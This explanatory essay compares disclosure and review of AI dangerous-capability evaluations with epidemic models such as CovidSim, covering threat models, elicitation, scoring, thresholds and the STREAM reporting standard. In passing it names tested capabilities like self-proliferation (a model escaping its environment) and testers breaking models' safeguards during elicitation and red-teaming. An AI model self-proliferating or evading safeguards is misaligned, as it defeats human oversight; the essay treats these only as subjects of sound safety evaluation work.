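# Publishing and peer-reviewing dangerous-capability evaluations of confidential AI systems

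## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and which parts are confidential?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a new model. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute run them too. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and an AI system's ability to act on its own beyond human control. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

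Outsiders can rarely check those results, because they usually cannot run the model as the testers ran it and often cannot see the questions. Many people expect the epidemiological models behind public-health policy to be published and independently reviewed. Whether developers should do the same with their evaluation methods depends partly on what a method consists of and what has to stay secret.

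A model, for this purpose, is a very large set of learned numbers, its weights. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A system is the model together with the tools, instructions, filters and monitoring around it. The difference matters for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, so a result for one need not hold for the other. (A system card, or model report, is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.)

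In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or its alignment fails.

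### From threat model to release decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which is an account of who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a small group that tries to produce a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training, but is held back by its lack of specialised laboratory technique. Given that threat model, a tester should measure whether the AI gives PhD-level advice on technique in a form that a novice can use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, more generally defines a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible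 path to harm. The same advice may help a beginner much more than a trained virologist.

Next come the tasks. Testers cannot carry out the harm itself, so they choose stand-ins. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four main forms:

- An automated question set puts many questions to the model, and software scores the answers.
- An agent task gives the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target computer.
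- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to draw out harmful help or get past its safeguards.
- A human uplift trial compares people who work with the AI model against people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

The first two methods are cheaper, faster and broader than the last two. The AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and plans to use them to decide when to run more expensive tests.

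OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how testers built one dangerous-capability evaluation, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had personally used, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each based on a realistic mistake and the failed outcome it led to. In each of the 156 questions, the model has to work out what went wrong.

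Then the testers try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They adjust the prompts and settings, add tools, give the model extra training, or break its safeguards. Many developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. Elicitation can change a score substantially. Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rose from 48.44% to 63.46% once OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Weak elicitation produces a low score that can be mistaken for safety, and a determined attacker may try harder than the testers did. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later score.

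Scoring turns answers into a number. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), used an exact-match rule for several tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect one:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a model that finds only three of four correct statements scores 0 on that question. With partial credit, the same model would score higher without being more capable. Open-ended answers also need a grader, either a human expert or another AI model, and graders make mistakes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester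 and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler error, in which people confuse the quality they care about with the metric that stands in for it and can then no longer judge whether the metric is a good one.

A score also needs a comparison group. OpenAI had 12 independent PhD experts take TroubleshootingBench. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a human reference score of 33% for one molecular biology test, a figure from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that supplied the test. That score is higher than the median for expert biologists, who each answered only questions matched to their own field. Beam answered all 200 questions and scored 48.5%. The difference in question selection favoured the humans.

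The threshold is the score at which the developer's view of the risk changes. OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. It consulted 14 outside experts for three newer biology tests, and says setting those thresholds is difficult. McCaslin and colleagues explain that failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but passing one is only weak evidence that the model has it.

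The last step is the conclusion about release, and two developers with similar scores can reach different ones. Beam beat the human reference on all four biology knowledge tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection still rated its biological risk "Limited", because its rule compares Beam with other open-weight models that anyone can already download. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", its threshold for the most serious cyber capability, and released the model with stronger safeguards. To predict either decision, a reader would have needed the developer's rules for interpreting the scores as well as the scores themselves.

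### Four things that can be secret, and four reasons

"The evaluation is confidential" can mean several things. A developer or institute can publish or withhold each of the following separately.

| Object | What it contains | Reasons for secrecy that apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Threat model, kind of task, elicitation, scoring, comparison group, threshold, rule of interpretation | Misuse, commercial value |
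| Test items | The questions or task files themselves, with the answer key | Keeping the test usable, misuse |
| Results | Scores, sample answers, conclusions | Commercial value, misuse |
| Model or system | Weights, internal versions, filters, tools | Theft, commercial value, misuse |

The confidential parts vary from case to case. OpenAI published Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench and an outline of the method, but it built the questions from procedures that are not available online and keeps Astra's weights encrypted. Reflection publicly released Beam's weights and used another organisation's questions.

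The most obvious reason for confidentiality is commercial value. Scores on an unreleased model show rivals how good it is, and elicitation can involve know-how that a company paid for. Shevlane and colleagues add that disclosure could also harm safety, because a competitor that learns it has fallen behind may rush its own release and cut its testing. The AI Security Institute gives code names to the companies and its testing exercises, partly to limit such leaks.

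The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard a model's weights, because a thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. That risk does not justify hiding a scoring rule.

The misuse concern is that published material could help someone cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues give as examples test datasets (which someone could use to train another model), elicitation techniques, and even results alone, since people who learn that something is possible may start working on it.

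The last reason is to keep the test usable. If questions get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the score can rise without any improvement in the ability being tested. Testers therefore keep some questions, called held-out items, secret. They often keep test details from the developer as well. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its test sessions, and it is still working out how to make its results credible to them "without revealing our full testing methodology".

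### Why the method can be public when the model is not

A method describes what goes into a model and what the testers do with the output. It contains none of the model's weights, and testers can apply it to any number of models. For example, Reflection ran SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on Beam, a model with public weights, and SecureBio ran it on a pre-release version of Astra, whose weights are not public. Beam scored 61% and Astra 65.9%, but the scores are not directly comparable because Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and SecureBio left refused questions out. Readers can tell this only because both developers published the scoring rule, which did not require releasing any weights.

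Publishing the method does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the test. Reproduction means running the same procedure on the same materials to see whether the result is the same, and here the materials include the model. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow this, since the version of the model, the software around it or the test itself may be private. If OpenAI published all 156 troubleshooting questions, an outsider with an ordinary account would put them to a system with its refusals and filters switched on, and perhaps to a later version of the model. If the outsider's score were far lower, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had made an error or the safeguards were working. Reviewers can be given access between an ordinary account and a copy of the weights, but publishing the method does not provide it.

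Peer review requires less. Qualified people who did not produce the work critically examine its method and conclusions, with or without a journal. They can do much of this by reading. In an uplift trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3, to write a hazardous laboratory plan. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A reviewer can see two weaknesses without using either model. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't measure what the models add to an internet search. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out an occasional success, especially when one Kimi user scored 56 points. Reflection admits that the sample is small, but its conclusion is stronger than the design supports.

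Validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. Reproducing a test's result cannot establish its validity, as two studies cited by CSIS show. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The other was a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, in which AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Both results could be reproducible, but written plans and finished laboratory work are different things to measure, so inferring laboratory success from a written plan requires a separate argument.

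### An invented example: 70% on a 400-question test

In an invented example, a developer builds a test of 400 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and sets the threshold at the experts' average score, which is 45%. A model scores 70%, which is 25 percentage points above the threshold.

On its own, the 70% shows only that 280 answers were marked correct. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 70%. If the model refused 40 questions and the developer counted the refusals as wrong, excluding them would raise the score to 78%.

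Chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between the model's score and the expert mean. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error on the model's score is about 4.5 points either way. The margin on the expert mean is roughly nine or ten points, given 12 experts whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The result is more likely to mislead because questions leaked, experts were working outside their field, or troubleshooting was never the obstacle in the threat model. The margins of error don't account for any of these problems.

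A reader would need the items below to trust the 70% and the developer's interpretation of it. Most of them are among the 28 reporting criteria of McCaslin and colleagues. A developer could supply them all without releasing the weights, and only the second item involves printing a question.

- The threat model: who would use the advice, for what harm, and why they would otherwise fail at troubleshooting.
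- A representative question with its answer, plus who wrote the questions and who else checked the answer key.
- The answer format and the scoring rule, including how it treats refusals and half-right answers.
- For open-ended answers, who or what did the grading, and how often independent experts agreed with the grades.
- The exact version of the model, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on.
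- The elicitation: prompts, tools, extra training, attempts per question and computing budget.
- The number of complete runs, and how far the scores varied between them.
- The experts: how many, from which fields, with how much time, what tools and what incentive, and whether they answered the same 400 questions.
- Whether the developer fixed the threshold before it saw the score, and what it would have done differently had the model scored 40%.
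- What the developer did to keep the questions out of the training data, and how it checked.

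## What did publication and review do for epidemiological models?

CovidSim, a computer simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic written at Imperial College London, is a good case for judging what disclosure achieves. It influenced a very large public decision, and its authors released the code only afterwards. Outsiders then read the code, re-ran it to check whether it reproduced the published numbers, and measured how much the results changed under different assumptions. Another kind of scrutiny, scoring predictions against what later happened, is easier to see in American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths.

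### What CovidSim computed

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used CovidSim in *Report 9* to estimate how many people would die in Great Britain and the United States under different public-health measures. Imperial published the report on 16 March 2020.

The program builds an artificial population from census data, class sizes and commuting distances, and places each simulated person in a household, school or workplace. Infectious people pass on the virus through contacts in those places or at random in the wider community. The team assumed that each early case infects 2.4 other people on average (the reproduction number, R0), and also tried values between 2.0 and 2.6. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people die, that 4.4% need a hospital bed, and that 30% of those in hospital need critical care.

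The team modeled a policy by changing the contact rates. Home isolation, for example, cut a sick person's contacts outside the household in the model by 75% for seven days, and the team assumed that 70% of households would comply.

With no measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of the simulated population became infected, and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The best package for slowing the epidemic without stopping it combined home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70. It still left around 250,000 deaths in Great Britain, and demand for critical-care beds was at least eight times what hospitals could supply in an emergency. Combining distancing for the whole population with home isolation, household quarantine and the closure of schools and universities reduced deaths over two years to between 5,600 and 48,000,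 depending on R0 and how early the measures began. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppressing the epidemic was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

The results influenced policy before anyone outside the team had checked the calculation. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policymaking in the UK and other countries in the preceding weeks. SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, considered *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020) on the day it came out. The government posted the paper the same day, with a notice that it had not been peer reviewed. In June the government posted it again among the SAGE papers and added that readers should treat the results as illustrations under a set of assumptions, not as a forecast.

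Readers could check a fair amount of the report without the code. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so if 81% were infected and 0.9% of those died, there would be roughly 475,000 deaths, which is close to the report's 510,000. Readers could also see where the inputs came from. The 30% figure for critical care came from early reports that one professor passed on in a personal communication, and the assumption that half of critical-care patients die was based on "expert clinical opinion".

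These inputs mattered a great deal. Ferguson and colleagues say they reached their conclusion about the UK only "in the last few days", after experience in Italy and the UK doubled the estimate of critical-care demand and the health service became more certain about its spare capacity. The advice changed because of better data on hospital patients, which a line-by-line review of the program would not have provided.

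### Why the code came out late, and what programmers made of it

Outsiders could not run the program in March. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (Jackson, 2020) quotes Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, explaining on Twitter on 22 March that he had written "thousands of lines of undocumented C" (a programming language) more than 13 years earlier to model influenza pandemics. He blamed the state of the code and did not cite commercial value or any danger in releasing it. Microsoft and GitHub, the code-sharing site, helped to clean up the code, and a version went online in April. According to Communications of the ACM, the software behind the report ran to about 15,000 lines, and the April release was not the original.

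Software engineers quickly criticised the release. Some objected to the structure of the original program, a single enormous file that had grown over many years and was hard to test. Others objected that the public version wasn't the program that had produced Report 9, so finding the public version sound would not show that the original was.

A more technical complaint was about repeatability. A simulation of this kind draws random numbers, so two runs normally differ, but a programmer can make a run repeatable by fixing the "seed" from which the random numbers start. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* lists among later changes that the code "is now deterministic", which implies that the March version was not, or not always. A lack of repeatability makes bugs harder to find. It matters little for an average over many runs, but Report 9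 used only one run for each scenario.

John Carmack, a well-known game programmer who helped clean up the code, judged it less harshly. In a comment that Imperial published, he said that it did better in automated checks than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were mostly in parts of the program that weren't in use. He was qualified to judge the code, but he wasn't a detached observer because he had worked on it.

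Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it. In *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a message sent to a mailing list for safety engineers on 6 May, Jones (2020) complained that he had "not had much luck in drumming up reviewers" for earlier models, and asked for help finding reviewers for the new release. CovidSim attracted volunteers because it was famous, but an obscure program might go years without a serious reader.

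### What the reproduction tested

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, re-ran the simulations on a high-performance computer in the university's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He did this for CODECHECK, a project he had co-founded the year before to independently run the code behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate on 29 May, more than ten weeks after Report 9.

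Eglen ran the released code and got output files identical to those that Ferguson's team had generated from it. He found small differences, "mostly under 5%", between his results and the numbers printed in Report 9. Imperial College London says the results differed because the code had become deterministic, the population files were slightly different, and the new figures were averages over ten runs.

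Eglen's runs showed that a program like the one described did produce the headline numbers, and that the clean-up had not changed them much. But the University of Cambridge stated that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. If the true hospitalisation rate had been half of what the team assumed, the team's runs and Eglen's would have contained the same error and still agreed to within 5%. They would also have shared any mistake in the program's logic that survived the clean-up. Eglen ran the rewritten program, not the original, and summarised the output with scripts that Ferguson supplied.

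Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues later addressed the complaint about the original program in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021). They obtained the closed-source version and reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and their attempts on a Linux machine failed. The critics were right that the March program was fragile, but the fragility does not seem to have distorted the published numbers.

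This kind of check did not require a ten-week delay. By 9 April, CODECHECK (2020) had published a certificate for a competing model of the British epidemic from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

Another Imperial paper shows that a successful reproduction is little evidence of validity. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, re-ran an analysis that estimated how much different measures had reduced transmission in Europe, and found it straightforward to reproduce. In Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*, Swedish researchers argue that an Imperial model of the effects of such measures, apparently the same one, had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions.

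### How far the results depended on the assumptions

Edeling and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how sensitive CovidSim is to its inputs. Many of the program's 940 inputs, such as vaccination settings, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers picked 60 inputs that might matter, then used trial runs to narrow these to 19. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range instead of a single value and ran the program up to 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

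They then compared the spread in the results with the spread in the inputs:

CVR = (average of σ/μ for the outputs) ÷ (average of σ/μ for the inputs)

Here σ is a quantity's standard deviation and μ its mean, so σ/μ is its uncertainty relative to its size. The ratio of the death count's σ/μ to the inputs' σ/μ would be 1 if the program passed on uncertainty unchanged. It was about 3.1 (0.6097 ÷ 0.1950) in the scenario with early, strict measures and about 2 in the scenario with later measures and a higher R0. Inputs that were uncertain by about 20% produced death counts that were uncertain by about 61% in the first scenario and 39% in the second.

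Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few improbable combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. Three inputs accounted for about half the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much distancing reduces contacts, and the delay before sick people isolate. Eglen's reproduction did not show any of this because it used the original input values.

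Edeling and colleagues also compared the simulated deaths with the deaths recorded in the UK. The simulated range did not capture the recorded deaths well in either scenario, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. However, Edeling and colleagues emphasise that Ferguson and colleagues never claimed their settings would match deaths in the coming months.

The study makes Report 9's precise death counts look much less reliable than a single number suggests. But both scenarios in the study used the same package of four measures, so it does not show that the ranking of policies would change. Ferguson and colleagues had reported that the ranking was stable across their own range of R0 and fatality rates from 0.25% to 1.0%. Policymakers needed the ranking, and the finding that hospitals would be overwhelmed, more than the figure of 8,700.

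The paper came out in February 2021, about eleven months after the decision. It also relied on help from the people under review, who advised on which inputs to include and answered questions. This made the reviewers somewhat less independent, but they probably could not have chosen sensibly from 940 inputs without that help.

### Scoring forecasts against recorded deaths

Report 9's main scenario could not be scored, because Britain did not let the epidemic run unchecked, but short-term forecasts could be. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted predictions every week before the outcome was known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly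 deaths in US states and territories over 79 weeks.

The teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers, so the score had to reward a range for being narrow and penalise it for missing. For one range, the standard formula is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where l and u are the lower and upper ends, d is the distance by which the true number falls outside the range (zero if it falls inside), and α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside. For a 95% range, α is 0.05. Suppose a team gives a 95% range of 100 to 200 deaths and 210 people die. Its score is 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, and lower is better. A more cautious team with a range of 80 to 240 scores only 160. The weighted interval score that Cramer and colleagues used combines scores like this over several ranges with the error of the central estimate.

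The baseline was a naive model that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week. Eighteen of the 27 models beat it, and the worst had more than three times its error. The best was an ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week and had 39% less error than the naive model. Many teams were badly overconfident. One team's 95% ranges contained the true number only 31% of the time, compared with 90% for the ensemble.

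The forecasts were also least accurate when people needed them most. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in all 50 states, the error at 20 weeks was roughly three to four times the one-week error.

The penalty for wide ranges also matters, because a team can avoid being wrong by giving an enormous range. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* gives an example from 2002, when Ferguson and others put future human deaths from BSE ("mad cow disease") in beef at between 50 and 50,000. The recorded total was eventually 177. The range was arguably correct, but it was so wide that a minister could have used it to justify almost any policy.

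A forecast can be scored without anyone publishing the program that produced it. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the organisers placed no restrictions on the code or information behind a forecast. To score one, they needed only a dated prediction and, later, a death count. A team could in principle have kept its model entirely secret and still built a public record of accuracy.

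### EPIFORGE, a checklist for reporting

Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, drew up a checklist called EPIFORGE, because their field had no reporting guideline of the kind that clinical trials have long used. They began before the pandemic, with 46 modellers and users of models who rated draft items from 1 to 10 in several rounds, and published the result in October 2021. Among other things, authors should:

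- document their methods, data sources and assumptions;
- state whether they made the forecast before or after the events;
- compare it with a simple benchmark;
- explain its uncertainty, including in non-technical language.

The checklist covers what researchers should report and explicitly does not prescribe how to model, so a bad model can satisfy every item. But it makes omissions visible, and other researchers can then grade them. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* turned the checklist into an 18-point score for the reporting quality of studies that map the risk of mosquito-borne viruses. AI evaluation has its own reporting standards, including the one by McCaslin and colleagues.

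Pollett and colleagues strongly encourage authors to release their code, but accept intellectual property and possible misuse as valid reasons for withholding it, provided that authors give the reason. Their example of the intellectual property concern comes from AI research. The misuse they describe is somebody running the model as a black box without understanding its limits, which is a much milder worry than a model helping somebody make a biological weapon.

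### How well does the comparison with AI evaluations hold?

Apart from that one example, these studies of epidemic models do not discuss AI, so the AI counterparts below are analogies, not findings from the studies.

| Scrutiny | Epidemiological example | Counterpart for an AI evaluation | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing code | Imperial's cleaned-up CovidSim, April 2020 | Publishing the prompts, tools, scoring program, instructions to graders and threshold | No access to the model; the developer can withhold sensitive questions |
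| Reproducing results | Eglen's re-run of Report 9 | Running the same test on the same version of the model with the same settings | Access to that version, plus the questions |
| Testing sensitivity to assumptions | Edeling and colleagues vary 19 inputs | Changing the elicitation, attempts per question, graders, treatment of refusals or comparison group | Saved answers for some changes, access to the model for others |
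| Scoring against outcomes | Cramer and colleagues score 28 models on deaths | Recording a prediction about real use or a later trial, then comparing it with the result | A dated prediction and an outcome that somebody can observe |

The comparison holds best for the public's position, because in both fields officials or companies base decisions that affect many people on calculations that very few can check. In both, the conclusion can depend on one or two inputs that a specialist could challenge on paper. Critical-care demand was such an input in Report 9, and in an AI evaluation it might be the threshold or a claim about what holds a novice back. Some sensitivity tests are even easier for AI than for CovidSim. A reviewer who has the model's saved answers can take a few minutes to recalculate a score with refusals counted differently, without a supercomputer or the model's weights.

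The comparison is much weaker on access. Anyone can observe an epidemic, at least through the death counts that health authorities publish. The London School could model the British outbreak without Imperial's permission, and Report 9 was one of four papers behind the consensus view of SAGE's modelling group on social measures. By May 2022 the Forecast Hub had collected predictions from 110 models. Having several models gave policymakers some protection against a mistake in any one program, even while its code was private. Outsiders can't observe an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives them access. From the published method alone, they can identify a flaw in the test but not what the correct score would have been. They can do more once the model is public, and much more if its weights are public too, as with Reflection's Beam.

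Published test questions can also contaminate a model's training data, whereas the virus did not change when Imperial put its code on GitHub. Cramer and colleagues do point out that publishing an epidemic forecast can change people's behaviour and so alter the outcome it predicted. That complicates scoring the forecast, but it is no reason to hide the program. For AI, the problem is mostly with publishing the questions and answers. Publishing a threshold or a rule for counting refusals reveals much less that a model could learn from.

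Learning from outcomes is the hardest part. If a developer restricts a model because of a bad test result and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or perhaps nobody tried. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths presented the same difficulty. But epidemiologists could also learn from frequent smaller outcomes, with up to 17,006 scorable observations for each model in the Forecast Hub. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose that one AI model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% for the first and 99% for the second, so such a decade would barely help to tell them apart.

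AI testers can still create smaller outcomes to check predictions against. Before a laboratory trial, a developer could use the model's score on a written test to predict how many novices will finish each stage with the model's help, record that prediction, and later publish it beside the result. The comparison would measure how well written answers predict practical work, a question on which the virology-protocol study and the 153-person laboratory trial cited by CSIS support different conclusions.

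## What do developers and institutes publish about their methods now?

Developers publish much more than scores, but seldom enough for an outsider to judge a test. Reporting checklists can reveal what is missing, as EPIFORGE can in epidemiology. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests, in 2025. The best-documented tests in that year's most detailed model reports fully or partly met only about half of its criteria.

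### How STREAM works

McCaslin and seven co-authors developed STREAM from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti. The three lead authors extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and collected comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and reworded the standard based on the scorers' feedback.

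The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria):** the threat model behind the test, the scores that would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring (9):** the number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
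- **Elicitation (3):** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- **Performance (3):** the main scores, their margins of error and the number of runs, and any results under other testing conditions.
- **Baseline (5):** who the human experts were, how they scored and how they took the test. A developer without a human baseline explains why and offers another comparison.
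- **Interpretation (5):** the conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, the time the safety team had before release, and any notable disagreements.

Nobody has to meet all 28 for a single test, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test needs no human graders, for example.

On each criterion, a report earns 1 point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the fuller standard, 0.5 for the minimum alone, and 0 for anything less. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer has to repeat the human scores for a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) even if the benchmark's own paper gives them. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if an independent party has seen them and attests to them publicly. In the authors' view, a report that falls short on any applicable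 criterion doesn't give enough information for independent scrutiny.

Like EPIFORGE, STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the work. Its first version covers only benchmarks. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary guidance for human uplift trials, which are usually closer to the real threat than benchmarks are.

### A thin and a full report of the 400-question test

The invented test from earlier had 400 laboratory troubleshooting questions, on which experts averaged 45% and the model scored 70%. The table shows how two developers might report it under six of the criteria.

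| Criterion | Thin report | Full report (1 point each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a score would show | "The model beat our experts." (0) | "We set these ranges before testing. Below 45% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting. Above 45% is only weak evidence that it has it, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work." |
| Number of questions | "The test has 400 questions, and we used them all." (1) | The same sentence |
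| Safeguards during testing | Nothing (0) | "Trained refusals were on and output filters were off. The model refused 40 questions, which we marked wrong. Two testers spent 30 hours trying to get past the refusals and failed." |
| Elicitation | "We asked the model to reason step by step and took one answer per question, with no tools or added software." (0.5) | The same, plus the prompt, how the testers chose it using separate practice questions, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length |
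| Margin of error | "70%" (0) | "70% (95% interval 65.5–74.5%), averaged over five complete runs." |
| Expert scores | "Experts averaged 45%." (0.5) | "Twelve experts averaged 45% (95% interval 35.5–54.5%). We use the mean because we want typical expert performance. All twelve answered all 400 questions." |

The thin report scores 2 points out of 6. The full one scores 6 and is perhaps half a page longer, and nothing in it would help someone build a weapon or copy the model. It would still score 6 if a third of the answer key were wrong, because STREAM gives no points for the key being right. Another criterion requires the developer to state who wrote the key and whether anyone checked it, and a reviewer might suspect errors from those details.

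### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to fit the checklist. The reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to compare.

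For most of the tests, two of the three authors graded the report independently, then met the third to settle disagreements. Only one author graded the Gemini report at first. The authors sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the exercise doesn't show whether outsiders would give the same grades, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

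The best-documented test in the o3 report was ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory procedures and met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. Yet 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more tests across the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. Much of the information missing from one report was therefore of a kind that a competitor had published. For SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

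None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues draw attention to three of these omissions:

- a sample question from the test;
- a full description of the elicitation;
- the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

They suggest that worries about misuse, commercial value or contamination may explain the missing questions and elicitation details. They also point out that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, and that publishing a single question causes very little contamination.

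Small details of a test's format can change the apparent result. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing anything, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. But a reader without specialist knowledge could not tell that the easier version might have been unable to show further progress.

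The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published studies, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. That changes the impression considerably, but the comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini.

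Anthropic reported giving Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". It included no sample question, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, and those abilities would matter very differently to a novice.

### Tests that outsiders cannot judge

Ho and Berg (2025) covered more companies in a review for Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Their review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers. As of June 2025, they could find no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether those companies had run such tests. Meta had reported some tests for Llama 4, but in less detail than Anthropic or OpenAI.

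Ho and Berg could interpret public benchmarks because the designers had described the method and usually printed example questions. Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or approached the top score on most of these benchmarks, though the virology test was the main exception. For the remaining tests, many of them private and harder, outsiders often had too little information to know what a score measured.

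Ho and Berg's example is an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet would indicate significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but the model report did not give its range. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme either. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a marking scheme for a bioweapons plan might be dangerous. But it's hard to see how knowing the highest possible score could help anybody plan an attack.

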